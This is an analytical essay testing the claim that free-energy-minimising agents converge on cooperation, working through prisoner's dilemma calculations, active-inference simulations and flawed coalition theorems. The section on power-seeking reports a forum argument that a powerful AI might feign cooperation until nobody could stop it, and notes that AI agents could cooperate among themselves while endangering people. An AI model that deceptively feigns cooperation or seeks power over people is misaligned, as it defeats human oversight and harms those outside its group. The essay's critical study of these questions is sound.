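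The log-preferences come from the preference prior, a probability distribution over outcomes that, oddly, represents what the agent wants as what it expects. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to an optimism bias. According to *As One and Many*, the preference prior is usually fixed, so the agent can't revise these expectations when outcomes fall short and can only act to make them come true.

Homeostasis then means staying in expected states. Suppose a robot's preference prior assigns a probability of 0.9 to having a well-charged battery and 0.001 to having an empty one. The surprise is 0.1 when the battery is well charged and 6.9 when it is empty. A robot that keeps its surprise low will return to its charger before its battery runs out, without a separate instruction to survive.

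### From survival to shared goals

The argument for cooperation has four steps:

1. An agent that lasts keeps its surprise low.
2. For an agent that lives among other agents, those others are a main source of surprise.
3. Shared models and predictable conduct lower surprise for everyone.
4. Interdependent agents therefore converge on cooperation, and may even come to form one larger agent.

Most of this argument is in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper from the AI company VERSES with Friston as first author. It calls existing as a distinct thing "self-evidencing", meaning that the thing keeps gathering evidence for a model of itself and its surroundings. Those surroundings nearly always include other agents, who model it in return.

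To explain why agents would share their models, the white paper uses the example of an elephant in a dark room. One person could identify it by feeling its tail, legs and trunk in turn, but six people telling each other what they feel would identify it much sooner, provided they all know what a trunk is. The white paper adds that agents who interact will come to share a generative model, or at least parts of one, which lets them predict each other. Shared models also provide shared narratives, from which shared goals emerge.

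The idea of a larger agent depends on Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of states that separates the inside of a thing from the outside, so that someone who knew the blanket's state would learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) uses a single-celled organism as an example. The cell's surface is the sensory part of the blanket, through which the world affects the cell. The filaments underneath, which move the cell, are the active part. In principle, a group of agents can also have a blanket, as a body made of cells does, and the same mathematics would then describe the group as a single agent.

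The white paper is more cautious about this last step and leaves open whether shared intelligence would amount to a new collective mind. It also argues that a good network needs people and machines with different experiences rather than interchangeable members.

### A simulation of two agents looking for food

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, tried to show how agents that each minimise free energy could behave intelligently as a group. They put two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Neither agent knew where it was. Each could move one cell at a time or stay put, and had a chemical sensor that gave an on-or-off signal. One agent's sensor was very good and the other's was very poor.

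Each agent had two equally desirable targets, one that both agents wanted and one that only it wanted. Kaufmann and colleagues switched two abilities on and off. The first let the weak agent work out its own position by watching where its partner went. The second, which they called goal alignment, made both agents ignore their private targets. They ran each of the four versions 180 times from starting points all around the ring, and used a group-level free energy to measure how well the system as a whole did.

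| Weak agent learns from partner | Goals aligned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The strong agent reached a target faster and more accurately than the weak one |
| Yes | No | The weak agent improved, but the group score didn't |
| No | Yes | The group score improved, but the weak agent was slower than in the version above |
| Yes | Yes | The weak agent and the group both did well |

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that alignment between individual and group "emerges endogenously", without outside incentives. But they chose the shared target themselves, and in the two aligned versions they set the alignment parameter to its maximum, which removed the private goals. They acknowledge that they assigned the shared goals for simplicity. They expect that such goals would emerge by themselves over a longer period, but left that for future work.

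The second version comes closest to testing whether dependence on a partner produces shared goals. The weak agent relied on the strong one for information and benefited from it, but both agents went to their shared and private targets about equally often.

Nothing in the simulation rewards defection either. An agent gives up nothing by going to the shared target, since its private target was no better, and it loses nothing when its partner arrives. The simulation therefore shows that one agent can benefit from watching another and that a pair does better on a common task when both pursue it, which is coordination by the definitions used here. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* cites this simulation among the works that establish the theory of shared intelligence. It lists working software for shared intelligence as still "aspirational", with a time frame of eight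 years.

### Predictable partners can be bad partners

In active inference, an outcome can be surprising because the agent had no reason to predict it or because it is far from what the agent prefers. The argument for cooperation seems strongest when these two meanings are conflated, so it helps to consider them separately.

Once you have worked out that a player defects in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, its moves carry no surprise. A generous version of tit-for-tat that forgives each defection with probability one third is harder to predict. However well you know the strategy, its response to a defection has an average surprise of 0.64 nats. If you wanted only to predict your partner, you would choose the constant defector.

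Sharing an accurate model doesn't stop one agent from exploiting another. In the folk-theorem equilibrium where I always cooperate and you defect every other round, you exploit me even though we both know the pattern and can predict each other without error.

Parasites and tyrants can keep their surprise low too. A tapeworm lives in a warm, steady environment and gets regular meals by taking them from its host. A prison governor can make several hundred people easy to predict by locking them in at the same time every evening. This lowers the governor's surprise and makes the prisoners' days predictable as well, though not in a way they prefer. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* warns of undesirable equilibria that resemble those of predators and prey, and says that designers will have to guard against abuses of power. Those warnings would be unnecessary if lower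 surprise guaranteed cooperation.

It also matters that the people in the dark room all want to know the same thing and lose nothing by telling. Suppose the room contains a gold coin instead of an elephant, and whoever picks it up can keep it. A person who touches the coin would benefit from saying nothing, or from calling out that it is on the other side of the room. Even if all six had the same concepts, language and picture of the room, they would still have a reason to mislead each other.

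Agents don't always reach a common model. According to *As One and Many*, simulated agents sometimes fail to achieve the synchrony that lets them share beliefs, and a preference for like-minded company can produce echo chambers, whose members hold very precise beliefs that are hard to change.

### Where the preferences come from

A supporter could correctly reply that being exploited is surprising in the other sense, because it is far from what the victim prefers. But that surprise depends on the victim's preferences, and the exploiter has its own and may be getting exactly what it expects.

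The formalism places almost no limits on those preferences. Da Costa and colleagues note that any scheme for optimising an objective can be recast as minimising surprise by treating the objective as the agent's preferences. The VERSES white paper treats a form of reinforcement learning as the special case in which the agent has one very precise preference, for reward, and hardly cares about anything else. A program that maximises its owner's profit at everyone else's expense can therefore also be described as an active-inference agent.

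The white paper's claim that shared models lead to shared goals has some basis in the mathematics. The preference prior is part of the generative model, so two agents that shared their entire models would also share their preferences. But the white paper says only that interacting agents will share at least some parts of their models, and designers usually hold the preferences fixed. Two agents can agree on every fact about a charger while each wants to be the one using it.

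Even identical preferences may not lead agents to cooperate. If you and I each want the highest payoff for ourselves, every number in our models could match and we would still be in conflict.

### A free-energy minimiser in a single prisoner's dilemma

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for temptation, 3 for reward, 2 for punishment and 1 for the sucker. We can make those numbers the log-preferences of an active-inference agent and calculate what it will do. Since the probabilities in a preference prior have to add up to 1, the log-preferences determine them:

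| Outcome | Log-preference | Probability in the preference prior | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| I defect, you cooperate | 4 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| We both cooperate | 3 | 0.24 | 1.44 |
| We both defect | 2 | 0.09 | 2.44 |
| I cooperate, you defect | 1 | 0.03 | 3.44 |

By this agent's own standards, the least surprising thing that can happen is that it defects against a cooperator.

Let *p* be the probability, in my estimate, that you will cooperate. If I cooperate, my expected log-preference is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. If I defect, it is 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Defecting is better by exactly 1, whatever I believe about you. I will see your move either way, so I learn the same amount from both actions, and the information terms cancel. The probability that I defect is then

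1 / (1 + exp(−γ)).

The agent defects with probability 0.5 at a precision of zero, 0.73 at a precision of 1, and 0.99 at a precision of 5. A researcher who ran it at a precision of 1 would see it cooperate in about 27% of games and could easily mistake that for goodwill, but all of this cooperation comes from the randomness in how the agent chooses.

Curiosity may not make up the difference. Suppose that you are one of two equally likely types, and that I would learn for certain which one by cooperating and learn nothing by defecting. The information gain from cooperating is then ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the most anyone can learn about a question with two possible answers. This is less than 1, so I would still defect more often than not. Curiosity could be enough to change that if my preferences were weaker or there were more types to tell apart. But I would then be cooperating to learn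 your type, and would have less reason to continue once I knew it.

Concern for the other player does change the result. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so the agent scores better by cooperating if its other-regarding weight λ is above one third. With λ at 0.5, it cooperates 62% of the time at precision 1 and 92% at precision 5. The agent minimises expected free energy with or without this concern, and only the preferences that the designer gave it differ.

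In a repeated game, an agent that plans ahead may find cooperation worthwhile for the reasons game theorists already give, and simulations of active-inference agents have explored when this happens. But the single-round game shows that lowering free energy gives an agent no reason to cooperate beyond those that come from the payoffs, its preferences and its beliefs about its partner.

### Power-seekers or cooperators

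Agents that want a predictable world can get one by taking control of it. *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy*, an online forum post, develops this idea through a chess game between Alice and Bob. Chess programs that score positions at random still play better when they search further ahead. The post attributes this to the programs reaching positions with more options, and it treats having more options as a form of power.

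What happens next on the board depends on both Alice's and Bob's moves, and Alice is uncertain what Bob will do. The less influence Bob has, the better she can predict the game. In the free-energy argument, uncertainty that comes from outside an agent is called "environmental variational free energy", and seeking power means reducing it.

The post is informal, and one reader asked for a derivation in a simple case. In the post's own example, if Alice could read Bob's mind, she could predict the whole game without reducing his influence. Alice can reduce her uncertainty by understanding Bob, making an agreement with him or dominating him, and free energy alone doesn't determine which she will choose.

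Another commenter objected that an agent needs energy to run and to organise its surroundings, and needs more as it grows, so it may exhaust its environment and collapse. This objection concerns physical energy, so it doesn't follow from the mathematics of variational free energy, but the need for physical energy does limit how far an agent can expand.

The same commenter thought that the best strategy depends on the game. In a single prisoner's dilemma, deception works best. When intelligent agents meet repeatedly and can all gain, which the commenter considered the usual situation, they do best by telling the truth and working together. The writer answered that a powerful AI might see the universe's resources as a fixed total and pretend to cooperate until nobody could stop it.

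The commenter replied that symbiosis would still be the better strategy, and gave domestication as an example of how people already live this way, with domesticated mammals outweighing wild ones ten to one. But people keep many of those animals in cages and kill them for food, and the commenter counts parasitism as a type of symbiosis. A world full of symbiosis in this sense may therefore contain a great deal of exploitation.

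Others argue from biology that the world selects for cooperators. Social insects and humans make up a remarkable share of animal life for their size. Ants and people both cooperate in enormous groups, even though ants, unlike people, can't plan. On this view, cooperation has led to more success than planning or seeking power, and the same may hold for AI systems.

The difficulty is that cells, ant colonies and human tribes all became cooperative within a group while competing with whatever was outside it. AI agents could likewise cooperate closely with each other and be very dangerous to people, if people were outside the group. Willingness to help isn't enough either, because an agent that helps anyone will also help people who want to do harm. In Axelrod's tournaments, cooperative programs did well partly because they could retaliate.

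The power-seeking argument and the biological one are partly compatible, because close cooperation within a group can be a very effective way to gain power over others. Whether that cooperation extends to everyone depends on the conditions that game theorists study, above all whether the stronger party will still need the weaker one later.

### Technical objections to the principle

A common complaint about the free-energy principle is that no observation could refute it, and Friston and colleagues largely agree. They call it almost tautological and say that, as a mathematical statement, it isn't falsifiable. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics. You can't learn how to throw a ball from that principle, but you can use it to calculate the ball's path once you know the details. Similarly, once a researcher commits to a particular generative model, they have a theory that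 observations could refute.

This is a reasonable defence of the principle, but it weakens the argument for cooperation. If the principle describes everything that lasts, it describes cooperators, parasites and tyrants equally well. A prediction that agents will cooperate has to come from the particular model, including the preferences built into it, which the principle can't justify.

Even the first step, that lasting agents keep their surprise low, needs the extra assumption that they stay within a narrow range of states. Friston and colleagues define a thing by the states it typically returns to, and measure surprise relative to those. Their mathematics also applies to things that wander over a wide range of states, whose average surprise is high. They add the assumption later, to describe living things.

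Another objection is that the usual derivation assumes a steady state, meaning that the probabilities of a thing's states don't change over time. Growing animals don't fit this well, and neither does an AI agent whose developer retrains it every few months. Friston and colleagues answer that the steady state needs to hold only over the period of interest. They also offer a second derivation, based on the paths a thing takes through its possible states, which doesn't need a steady state. It requires only that the inside and the outside affect each other through the blanket and never directly.

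In their derivation, Friston and colleagues define the belief that an internal state of a system with a Markov blanket encodes as the correct probability distribution over the outside world, given what the blanket senses. The divergence between belief and truth is therefore zero by definition. This makes it possible to describe the system as if it were drawing inferences, but it isn't evidence that the system calculates them. Gottwald and Braun make a general distinction between models meant to represent an agent's actual reasoning and "as if" models that only describe its behaviour.

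The distinction matters when researchers apply the idea to groups. *As One and Many* reports that hardly any earlier work had connected the generative model of a group to those of its members. Its simulation combines several agents into a single agent that chooses among three options with uncertain results. The researchers placed the agents inside a fixed Markov blanket and didn't try to explain how a group would come to have one. Even in this simple case, the group's model was related to its members' models in complicated ways.

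Knowing that a group has a Markov blanket also doesn't tell us how its members treat each other. A galley with chained rowers has a clear boundary, senses its surroundings through a lookout and moves as a unit. We could describe it as a single agent that keeps its surprise low, and the description would be just as accurate if the rowers were volunteers.

A group also may not do well as a whole even when each member does well individually. In simulated games, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that agents choosing actions to minimise their own expected free energy did not necessarily minimise the group's total.

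## Theorems about groups of free-energy minimisers

A prisoner's dilemma shows why a group's total free energy can stay high even when each member acts to lower its own. My action affects your free energy as well as mine, but if I minimise only my own, I ignore the effect on you. A joint minimiser would choose both our actions to lower the total.

In what follows, joint free energy means that sum, and not the free energy of the group treated as one larger agent.

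### Free-Energy Equilibria

*Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Nash equilibrium to agents that minimise free energy. In a free-energy equilibrium, no agent can lower its own free energy by changing only its own policy (its rule for choosing actions). Hyland's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), gives a longer treatment.

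Hyland gives each agent a habit, written as a prior policy π⁰, and a precision β that sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher payoffs. In a single-round game, the agent chooses the policy π with the lowest value of

G = D[π ‖ π⁰] − β × (expected payoff).

The divergence D is the cost of departing from habit. In equilibrium, each agent takes each action with a probability proportional to

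π⁰(action) × exp(β × expected payoff of that action).

An agent with a precision of zero just follows its habit. As precision grows, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria, which Hyland proves.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player whose opponent cooperates with probability *p* expects 3*p* from cooperating and 1 + 4*p* from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + *p*. The table compares a joint minimiser, which sets both policies, with two players who each minimise their own free energy. Neither player has a habit of favouring one action.

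| Precision β | Each alone: chance of cooperating | Average payoff | Jointly: chance of cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.25 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.63 | 80% | 2.76 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 1.02 | 99.4% | 2.99 |

As precision rises, each player gets better at pursuing its own payoff, but both earn less. Two players who chose by coin toss would earn more than twice as much as two players with a precision of 5.

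A habit of cooperating can limit defection, but less so as precision rises. If both players start with a 90% habit of cooperating, they cooperate 64% of the time at a precision of 1 but only about 5% of the time at a precision of 5.

Hyland also considers players who tie their choices to a shared random signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. A signal could help in chicken by assigning one driver to swerve and the other to go straight. It doesn't help in a single prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Repeating the game a fixed number of times doesn't help in the limit either. The free-energy equilibria without a shared signal approach Nash equilibria, and backward induction shows that both players defect in every round of a Nash equilibrium.

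Under one further assumption, Hyland separates out a part of the agent's objective that covers its preferences about what other agents observe and do. Empathy or a dislike of inequality would belong to this part. But an agent has such preferences only if its preference model includes them, so the question of where they come from remains.

These theorems describe where agents could settle, but not whether they get there. They assume that every agent knows the game, the others' payoffs and the others' policies, and they hold beliefs about the world fixed. Hyland shows that an equilibrium always exists in single-round games, but whether one exists in longer games with hidden information is an open problem. Learning agents may also cycle or behave chaotically and never settle. The free-energy argument for cooperation depends on explaining how a group comes to have coherent collective beliefs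 and desires, a problem Hyland considers still largely unsolved.

### Measuring the missing cooperation

Hyland and colleagues propose studying cooperation by contrasting free-energy equilibria with joint minimisation. The simplest contrast is the difference between the two. In the table above, each player loses 1.13 by minimising separately at a precision of 1, and 1.97 at a precision of 5.

This is a useful measure of how much a group is losing, though it doesn't identify the cause. In the stag hunt described earlier, two players with a precision of 5 can settle into hunting hares and earn about 1 each, whereas a joint minimiser would earn them nearly 4 each. That loss comes from poor coordination, since neither player would gain by deserting a partner who hunted the stag.

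Joint minimisation is also a benchmark, not a prediction. A player with an other-regarding weight λ of 0.5 and doubled precision acts as the joint minimiser would. A researcher who programs agents to lower their joint free energy therefore makes them care as much about each other as about themselves, which is why they cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

Changing the payoffs can close most of the gap without any such concern. With a fine of 3 for every defection, selfish players cooperate 77% of the time at a precision of 1 and 99% at a precision of 5. But someone has to impose the fine, and Hyland warns that agents with strong habits may need larger incentives than fully rational ones.

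### A free energy for coalitions

Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues make a bolder claim in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (April 2026), which introduced what they call the Game-Theoretic Free Energy Principle. They restated the principle in May, with a more explicit proof, in *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026).

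The principle concerns coalitions. A coalition is any subset of the players, including a single player or nobody at all. In the May version, its value *v* is the highest total payoff its members can get by coordinating their actions, and its energy is −*v*. The principle looks for the probability distribution P over coalitions that minimises a collective free energy:

F(P) = (expected energy) − (1/β) × (entropy of P).

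Entropy is higher when the probability is spread over more coalitions. The solution is a Gibbs distribution, in which each coalition's probability is proportional to exp(β*v*). This is a standard result from statistical physics, and the proof is correct. When β is large, nearly all the probability goes to the coalitions with the highest value.

Bouchaffra and colleagues turn coalitions into behaviour by drawing one coalition at random from this distribution. Its members carry out their best joint plan, and everyone else takes a default action. Theorem 2 of the May paper states that the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium. With N players, none can gain more than N ln 2 / β by changing its own policy, and this limit shrinks to zero as β grows.

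If that were true in general, selfish players with high precision would have almost no reason to abandon the plan with the highest total payoff, even in the prisoner's dilemma.

### The theorem fails in the prisoner's dilemma

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation gives the pair its highest total, 6. If the default action is defection, a player in a coalition of one faces a defector and does best by defecting too, for a payoff of 1. The coalition values are therefore 0 for the empty coalition, 1 for either player alone and 6 for the pair, so the weights are 1, exp(β), exp(β) and exp(6β).

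The plan is for both players to cooperate when the pair forms and defect otherwise. A player who always defects instead gains 2 whenever the pair forms and loses nothing when it doesn't.

| β | Chance that the pair forms | My gain from always defecting | Most I could gain according to the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 1.65 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 98% | 1.97 | 1.39 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 2.00 | 0.28 |
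| 10 | nearly 100% | 2.00 | 0.14 |

The actual gain already exceeds the theorem's limit at a precision of 1. As precision increases further, the limit keeps falling while the gain rises towards 2. Choosing cooperation as the default action changes the intermediate values, but the gain still approaches 2.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Bouchaffra and colleagues correctly show that no other distribution over coalitions can raise the expected coalition value by more than N ln 2 / β. They then apply the same limit to the payoff of one player who deviates, but a player can gain while the total falls. When I defect against you and you cooperate, my payoff rises by 2 and yours falls by 3, so our total falls by 1. Bouchaffra and colleagues also state that the random draw of a coalition doesn't depend on the deviation. If so, my defection doesn't change the expected coalition value,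 and the limit doesn't apply to it.

The proof in the April paper makes a similar jump, from the free energy of the whole system to that of one agent. It also defines the approximation error as the amount by which deviating raises an agent's free energy, but a Nash equilibrium requires a limit on how much deviating can lower it.

Both papers also state a converse, that at high precision the most valuable coalitions correspond to Nash equilibria. This fails in the same game, because the most valuable coalition is the pair, whose plan is mutual cooperation, but the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

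### Can an extra assumption rescue it?

The theorem applies to any finite stochastic game, in which each player has its own utility function, so it doesn't assume shared payoffs. The conclusion would follow if payoffs were shared, because players with a common score have no reason to defect, as in the earlier example of a single owner.

Binding agreements would also make the plan stable, because a player drawn into the pair could no longer choose to defect. Cooperative game theory, which studies coalitions, often assumes such agreements. But in a Nash equilibrium every player is free to change strategy and none wants to, so the theorem would no longer be about Nash equilibria. The cooperation would also be due to whoever enforced the agreements.

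A third repair keeps the Gibbs distribution and changes the energy. Mutual cooperation gets a score of 0, each outcome with one defector gets 2, and mutual defection gets 3. Game theorists call this score a potential because, whenever one player switches its action, the score changes by as much as that player's payoff does. If each outcome's energy is minus its potential, the Gibbs distribution puts 56% of the probability on mutual defection at a precision of 1, and 99% at a precision of 5.

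So free energy and Nash equilibrium can be linked in this game, and the version that works predicts defection.

### Contribution and sensory precision

Both papers also make a prediction about how much each agent contributes to its group. They measure this with the Shapley value, the average amount an agent adds to a coalition's value over all the orders in which the agents could join. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player adds 1 by joining first and 5 by joining second, so its Shapley value is 3.

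A related quantity, the Harsanyi dividend, is what a coalition can produce beyond the contributions of its smaller parts. For our pair it is 6 − 1 − 1, or 4. Bouchaffra and colleagues interpret a positive dividend as emergent cooperation, and consider it an advantage that the dividend can be calculated without observing behaviour. But the dividend measures what the players could gain by cooperating, so it is 4 here whether they cooperate or defect.

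The prediction is that an agent's Shapley value first rises and then falls as its sensory precision increases. An agent with noisy senses can't contribute much. An agent with very precise senses supposedly becomes overconfident in its own view and neglects the others.

Bouchaffra and colleagues use the same parameter, β, for sensory precision, for the sharpness of the distribution over coalitions and for how rationally an agent behaves. This is a strong assumption, because an agent can sense precisely and still behave irrationally.

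### From a stationary point to "full cooperation"

The introduction to the May paper claims more than an inverted U. It also claims that when every agent operates at its own peak, the collective free energy is at its minimum and the system organises itself into "a globally adaptive state of full cooperation".

Theorem 3 is much weaker. It assumes that each agent's Shapley value depends only on that agent's own precision and has an inverted-U shape. Under these assumptions, the collective free energy is stationary, with zero slope, when all the agents are at their peaks. A stationary point can be a maximum as well as a minimum, so the theorem does not show that the collective free energy is minimised there.

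As written, the proof sets the collective free energy equal to the sum of the Shapley values plus a constant, so free energy is highest where those values peak. Energy is minus value in this framework, so the proof may be missing a minus sign. Restoring it would make free energy lowest at that point, but the theorem still wouldn't show that agents move towards it. Bouchaffra and colleagues acknowledge this after the proof, where they leave attraction and self-organisation as a hypothesis for future work.

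The assumption about precision matters more for our question. If one agent's precision has no effect on another's contribution, each agent can tune itself separately, and the group needs no coordination to maximise its total. That removes the interdependence that makes cooperation difficult. The theorem also does not show whether an agent would want to operate at the point where it contributes most.

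### What the experiments tested

An experiment on cooperation needs agents that give something up by contributing. None of the tests in the two papers clearly has this feature.

The April paper reports an inverted U in three systems: 50 neurons with a peak at a precision of 0.71, 30 fish with a peak at 2.70, and a team of 5 reinforcement learners with a peak at 2.59. In fact, Bouchaffra and colleagues simulated no spiking neurons, swimming fish or learning. They used one formula for all three, in which a coalition of *k* agents out of N has the value

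−(*k*/2) ln 2π + ½ ln(1 + *k*β) − ½ − αβ²*k*/N.

They added the final term, a penalty for excessive precision, to represent overfitting. Without it, an agent's Shapley value keeps rising with β instead of following an inverted U. They also chose α to put the peaks for the fish and the learners close to the values they report. For the neurons, the formula with the stated α of 0.025 peaks at about 3.15, far from 0.71. The variation between repeated runs is random noise they added to the results. These calculations therefore illustrate the prediction but don't test it.

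The May paper uses real data from drone recordings of vehicles at Swiss roundabouts. A linear model predicted each vehicle's next five positions from its previous ten, with varying amounts of noise added to the recorded positions. The vehicles' estimated contributions to the prediction peaked at a precision of about 4.13. The highest precision tested was 5, so there was little room to observe a decline. This experiment can show how noise affects forecasting, but the vehicles' movements had already been recorded, so the drivers made no decisions during it.

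Bouchaffra and colleagues then built a control task in which ten simulated vehicles learned to follow recorded paths. Each vehicle lost points for straying from its own path and 10 points for a collision. An algorithm that adjusts sensory precision during learning did as well as the best fixed setting over 200 episodes. A vehicle gained nothing directly from another's delay. Two vehicles whose paths crossed might still have faced something like the game of chicken, with each preferring that the other brake. The average reward per vehicle wouldn't show whether one vehicle always gave way.

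The last test was a flocking model with 100 agents, which were most closely aligned at a precision of about 9.15. They were programmed to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. They had no competing goal and lost nothing by turning with the flock.

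## Simulations of active-inference agents in dilemma games

Several research groups have made active-inference agents play the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or the stag hunt for hundreds of rounds. Pairs of agents with entirely selfish preferences have learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where each could gain by defecting. But a small change, such as making one agent learn faster, can leave both defecting permanently.

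### Two identical learners

In the model by Demekas and colleagues, each agent has log-preferences of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, based only on its own payoff. After every round, it observes what both players did and estimates the chance that its partner will cooperate next, separately for each action it could take itself. After mutual defection, for example, it has one estimate for if it cooperates and another for if it defects again.

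All these estimates start at 50%. After each round, the agent adds a fixed learning rate, η, to its count of whatever just happened. It looks only one round ahead and always takes the action with the lower expected free energy.

Two identical agents begin by defecting because they expect defection to yield 4 or 2, and cooperation 3 or 1, with equal odds in each case. Because both keep defecting, each lowers its estimate of the chance of getting 4. Eventually they both try cooperating in the same round and get 3 each.

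Mutual cooperation is new to the two agents, so their estimates of what follows it are still at 50%. Both therefore defect, and each gets a payoff of 2. They have already learned to cooperate after mutual defection, so they cooperate again, then defect again, and keep alternating. Once they have learned that defecting after mutual cooperation also leads to mutual defection, they cooperate in every round.

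Demekas and colleagues calculate that the agents first cooperate after about R₁/η rounds, where R₁ is a constant set by the payoffs and η is the learning rate. For these payoffs, their equation gives an R₁ of about 2.5, so agents with an η of 0.3 defect for 9 rounds before first cooperating. The paper puts the start of permanent cooperation at 1.5 × R₁/η rounds, but its equations imply 3 × R₁/η. The longer time makes sense because the agents need as many disappointments after mutual cooperation as after mutual defection, but get one only every other round while alternating between the two. With η at 0.3, they alternate for about 18 rounds and cooperate permanently from about round 28.

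It is less obvious why they try cooperating at all. Their score adds the expected payoff to a bonus for uncertainty about the outcome, which is the form that expected information gain takes when an agent sees every result clearly. After mutual defection, with η at 0.3, the scores are as follows (higher is better here):

| Action | Estimated chance that the partner cooperates | Expected payoff | Bonus for uncertainty | Total |
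|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, at the start | 50% | 3.00 | 0.69 | 3.69 |
| Defect, after 9 rounds | 14% | 2.27 | 0.40 | 2.67 |
| Cooperate, not yet tried | 50% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 2.69 |

Even after nine rounds, defecting has the higher expected payoff. The agents cooperate because they are less sure what will happen if they cooperate than if they defect. With these payoffs, an agent that considered only its expected payoff would defect forever, since it would always expect a little more than 2 from defecting. Once the agents have cooperated and received 3, the payoffs are enough to keep them cooperating.

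### What identical agents learn

Identical agents that choose without randomness always make the same move as each other, so neither ever sees a round in which one cooperates and the other defects. Each learns that its partner's move will match its own, which leaves a choice between a payoff of 2 for defecting and 3 for cooperating.

This is different from reciprocity. Demekas and colleagues expected their agents to learn to predict revenge, but revenge comes in a later round, and these agents don't look that far ahead. They learn about the partner's move in the same round, which can't be a response to their own. An agent that took this into account would use the same estimate of the partner's move for both of its own possible actions. Defecting would then be better by 1 whatever the estimate was, as in the earlier single-round calculation.

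The agents in effect follow the philosophers' argument for cooperating with a copy of oneself. Their forecasts are accurate as long as the partner is a copy. The cooperation counts as emergent because nobody wrote it into the agents' goals, although the designers did supply the copy and the separate estimates.

To find out what rule an agent had learned, Demekas and colleagues switched off its learning and had it play against random moves. It played Pavlov, but it had learned only the half of that rule for matching moves. It had never seen mismatched moves while learning, so its estimates for those cases were still at 50%, which is enough to make it defect, as Pavlov does after mismatched moves.

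These agents aren't easy to exploit. The same equations imply that a new agent with a learning rate of 0.3, playing against a constant defector, would cooperate four times, at longer and longer intervals, and then never again.

### Agents that learn at different speeds

Suppose one agent has a learning rate of 0.3 and the other 0.2. The faster one is ready to cooperate after 9 rounds, but the slower one needs 13. The faster agent cooperates alone, gets the worst payoff, and becomes less confident that cooperating will benefit it. The slower one gets the best payoff and becomes more inclined to defect, and both then defect.

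The two agents may still recover if they later happen to cooperate in the same round, after which they start alternating and end up cooperating for good. Otherwise they stay in mutual defection, even though they differ from the successful pair only in how fast they learn. Demekas and colleagues found that similar learning rates generally help, though the pattern of which combinations succeed is complicated.

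Agents also reached cooperation with more combinations of learning rates when they sometimes randomly took the action with the worse score, because a random choice can get them out of mutual defection. Pairs with equal learning rates still cooperated most often. With unequal rates or random choice, some agents learned to defect or cooperate unconditionally, and others learned something like tit-for-tat.

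Two copies of one AI system would pass this test of similarity more easily than systems from two different companies. But even copies would become less alike if each kept learning from its own experience.

### When moves go wrong

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, ran a similar model in runs of 5,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They added random errors, so an agent that meant to cooperate occasionally defected, or the reverse. One type of agent assumed every move was intended, while the other tried to infer what its partner had meant to do.

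Without errors, agents that inferred intentions and simpler agents that didn't both cooperated almost perfectly with their own kind. When 5% of moves went wrong, pairs that inferred intentions did better. But between error rates of 10% and 15%, their cooperation fell abruptly to about a quarter of rounds, and they earned less than the simpler agents, whose cooperation had declined gradually.

With an error rate of 5%, an agent considering a single round will attribute a defection to error only if it was already more than 95% sure that its partner meant to cooperate. More frequent errors lower that threshold, but they also provoke more retaliation. Retaliation is deliberate, so a partner is right to infer hostility from it, and retaliates in turn. Two agents that are good at reading intentions can therefore lose trust in each other. This loss of trust didn't happen against tit-for-tat, whose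 rule never changes.

Curiosity again helped start cooperation. Between about rounds 15 and 25 of games against tit-for-tat with 10% errors, agents that inferred intentions had much more to learn from cooperating than from defecting. This raised their probability of cooperating to about 90%. After that they had little left to learn, and the payoffs alone kept them cooperating, because tit-for-tat rewards cooperation. When Mahadew and Shock removed the information terms from the score, inferring intentions no longer gave an advantage.

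Both types of agent exploited Pavlov whenever there were any errors. Without errors, constant defection against Pavlov earns no more than steady cooperation would, but it cuts Pavlov's average payoff from 3 to 0.5. Nothing in the agents' preferences counted against doing their partner this much harm for no gain.

### Chicken, then a stag hunt

To keep their agents from learning in lockstep, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues had them update their forecasts at random intervals of 18 to 30 rounds and choose actions with some randomness. Each agent kept a separate estimate of how inclined every other agent was to cooperate and did not know the others' payoffs.

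The agents played chicken for 500 rounds. The payoffs then changed gradually into those of a stag hunt. The researchers repeated this 50 times in each of five conditions, one with two players and four with three. (The two-player payoffs they print for chicken are unusual, since giving way to a defector pays 3 and mutual cooperation only 2. Each player still does best by doing the opposite of the other.)

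In the chicken phase, all but one of the two-player runs settled with one agent cooperating and the other defecting. With three players, one always defected while the other two cooperated. This meets the definition of exploitation, though neither cooperator could have done better by defecting.

The stag hunts came out very differently depending on how many hunters a successful hunt required. The last column gives the point at which a selfish player does better by hunting, calculated from the payoffs on the assumption that the other players decide independently:

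| Players | Hunters needed | What happened | Hunting pays if each other player hunts with a probability above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Most pairs hunted together | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | All three hunted in every run | 19% |
| 3 | 3 | Nobody hunted in any run | 71% |
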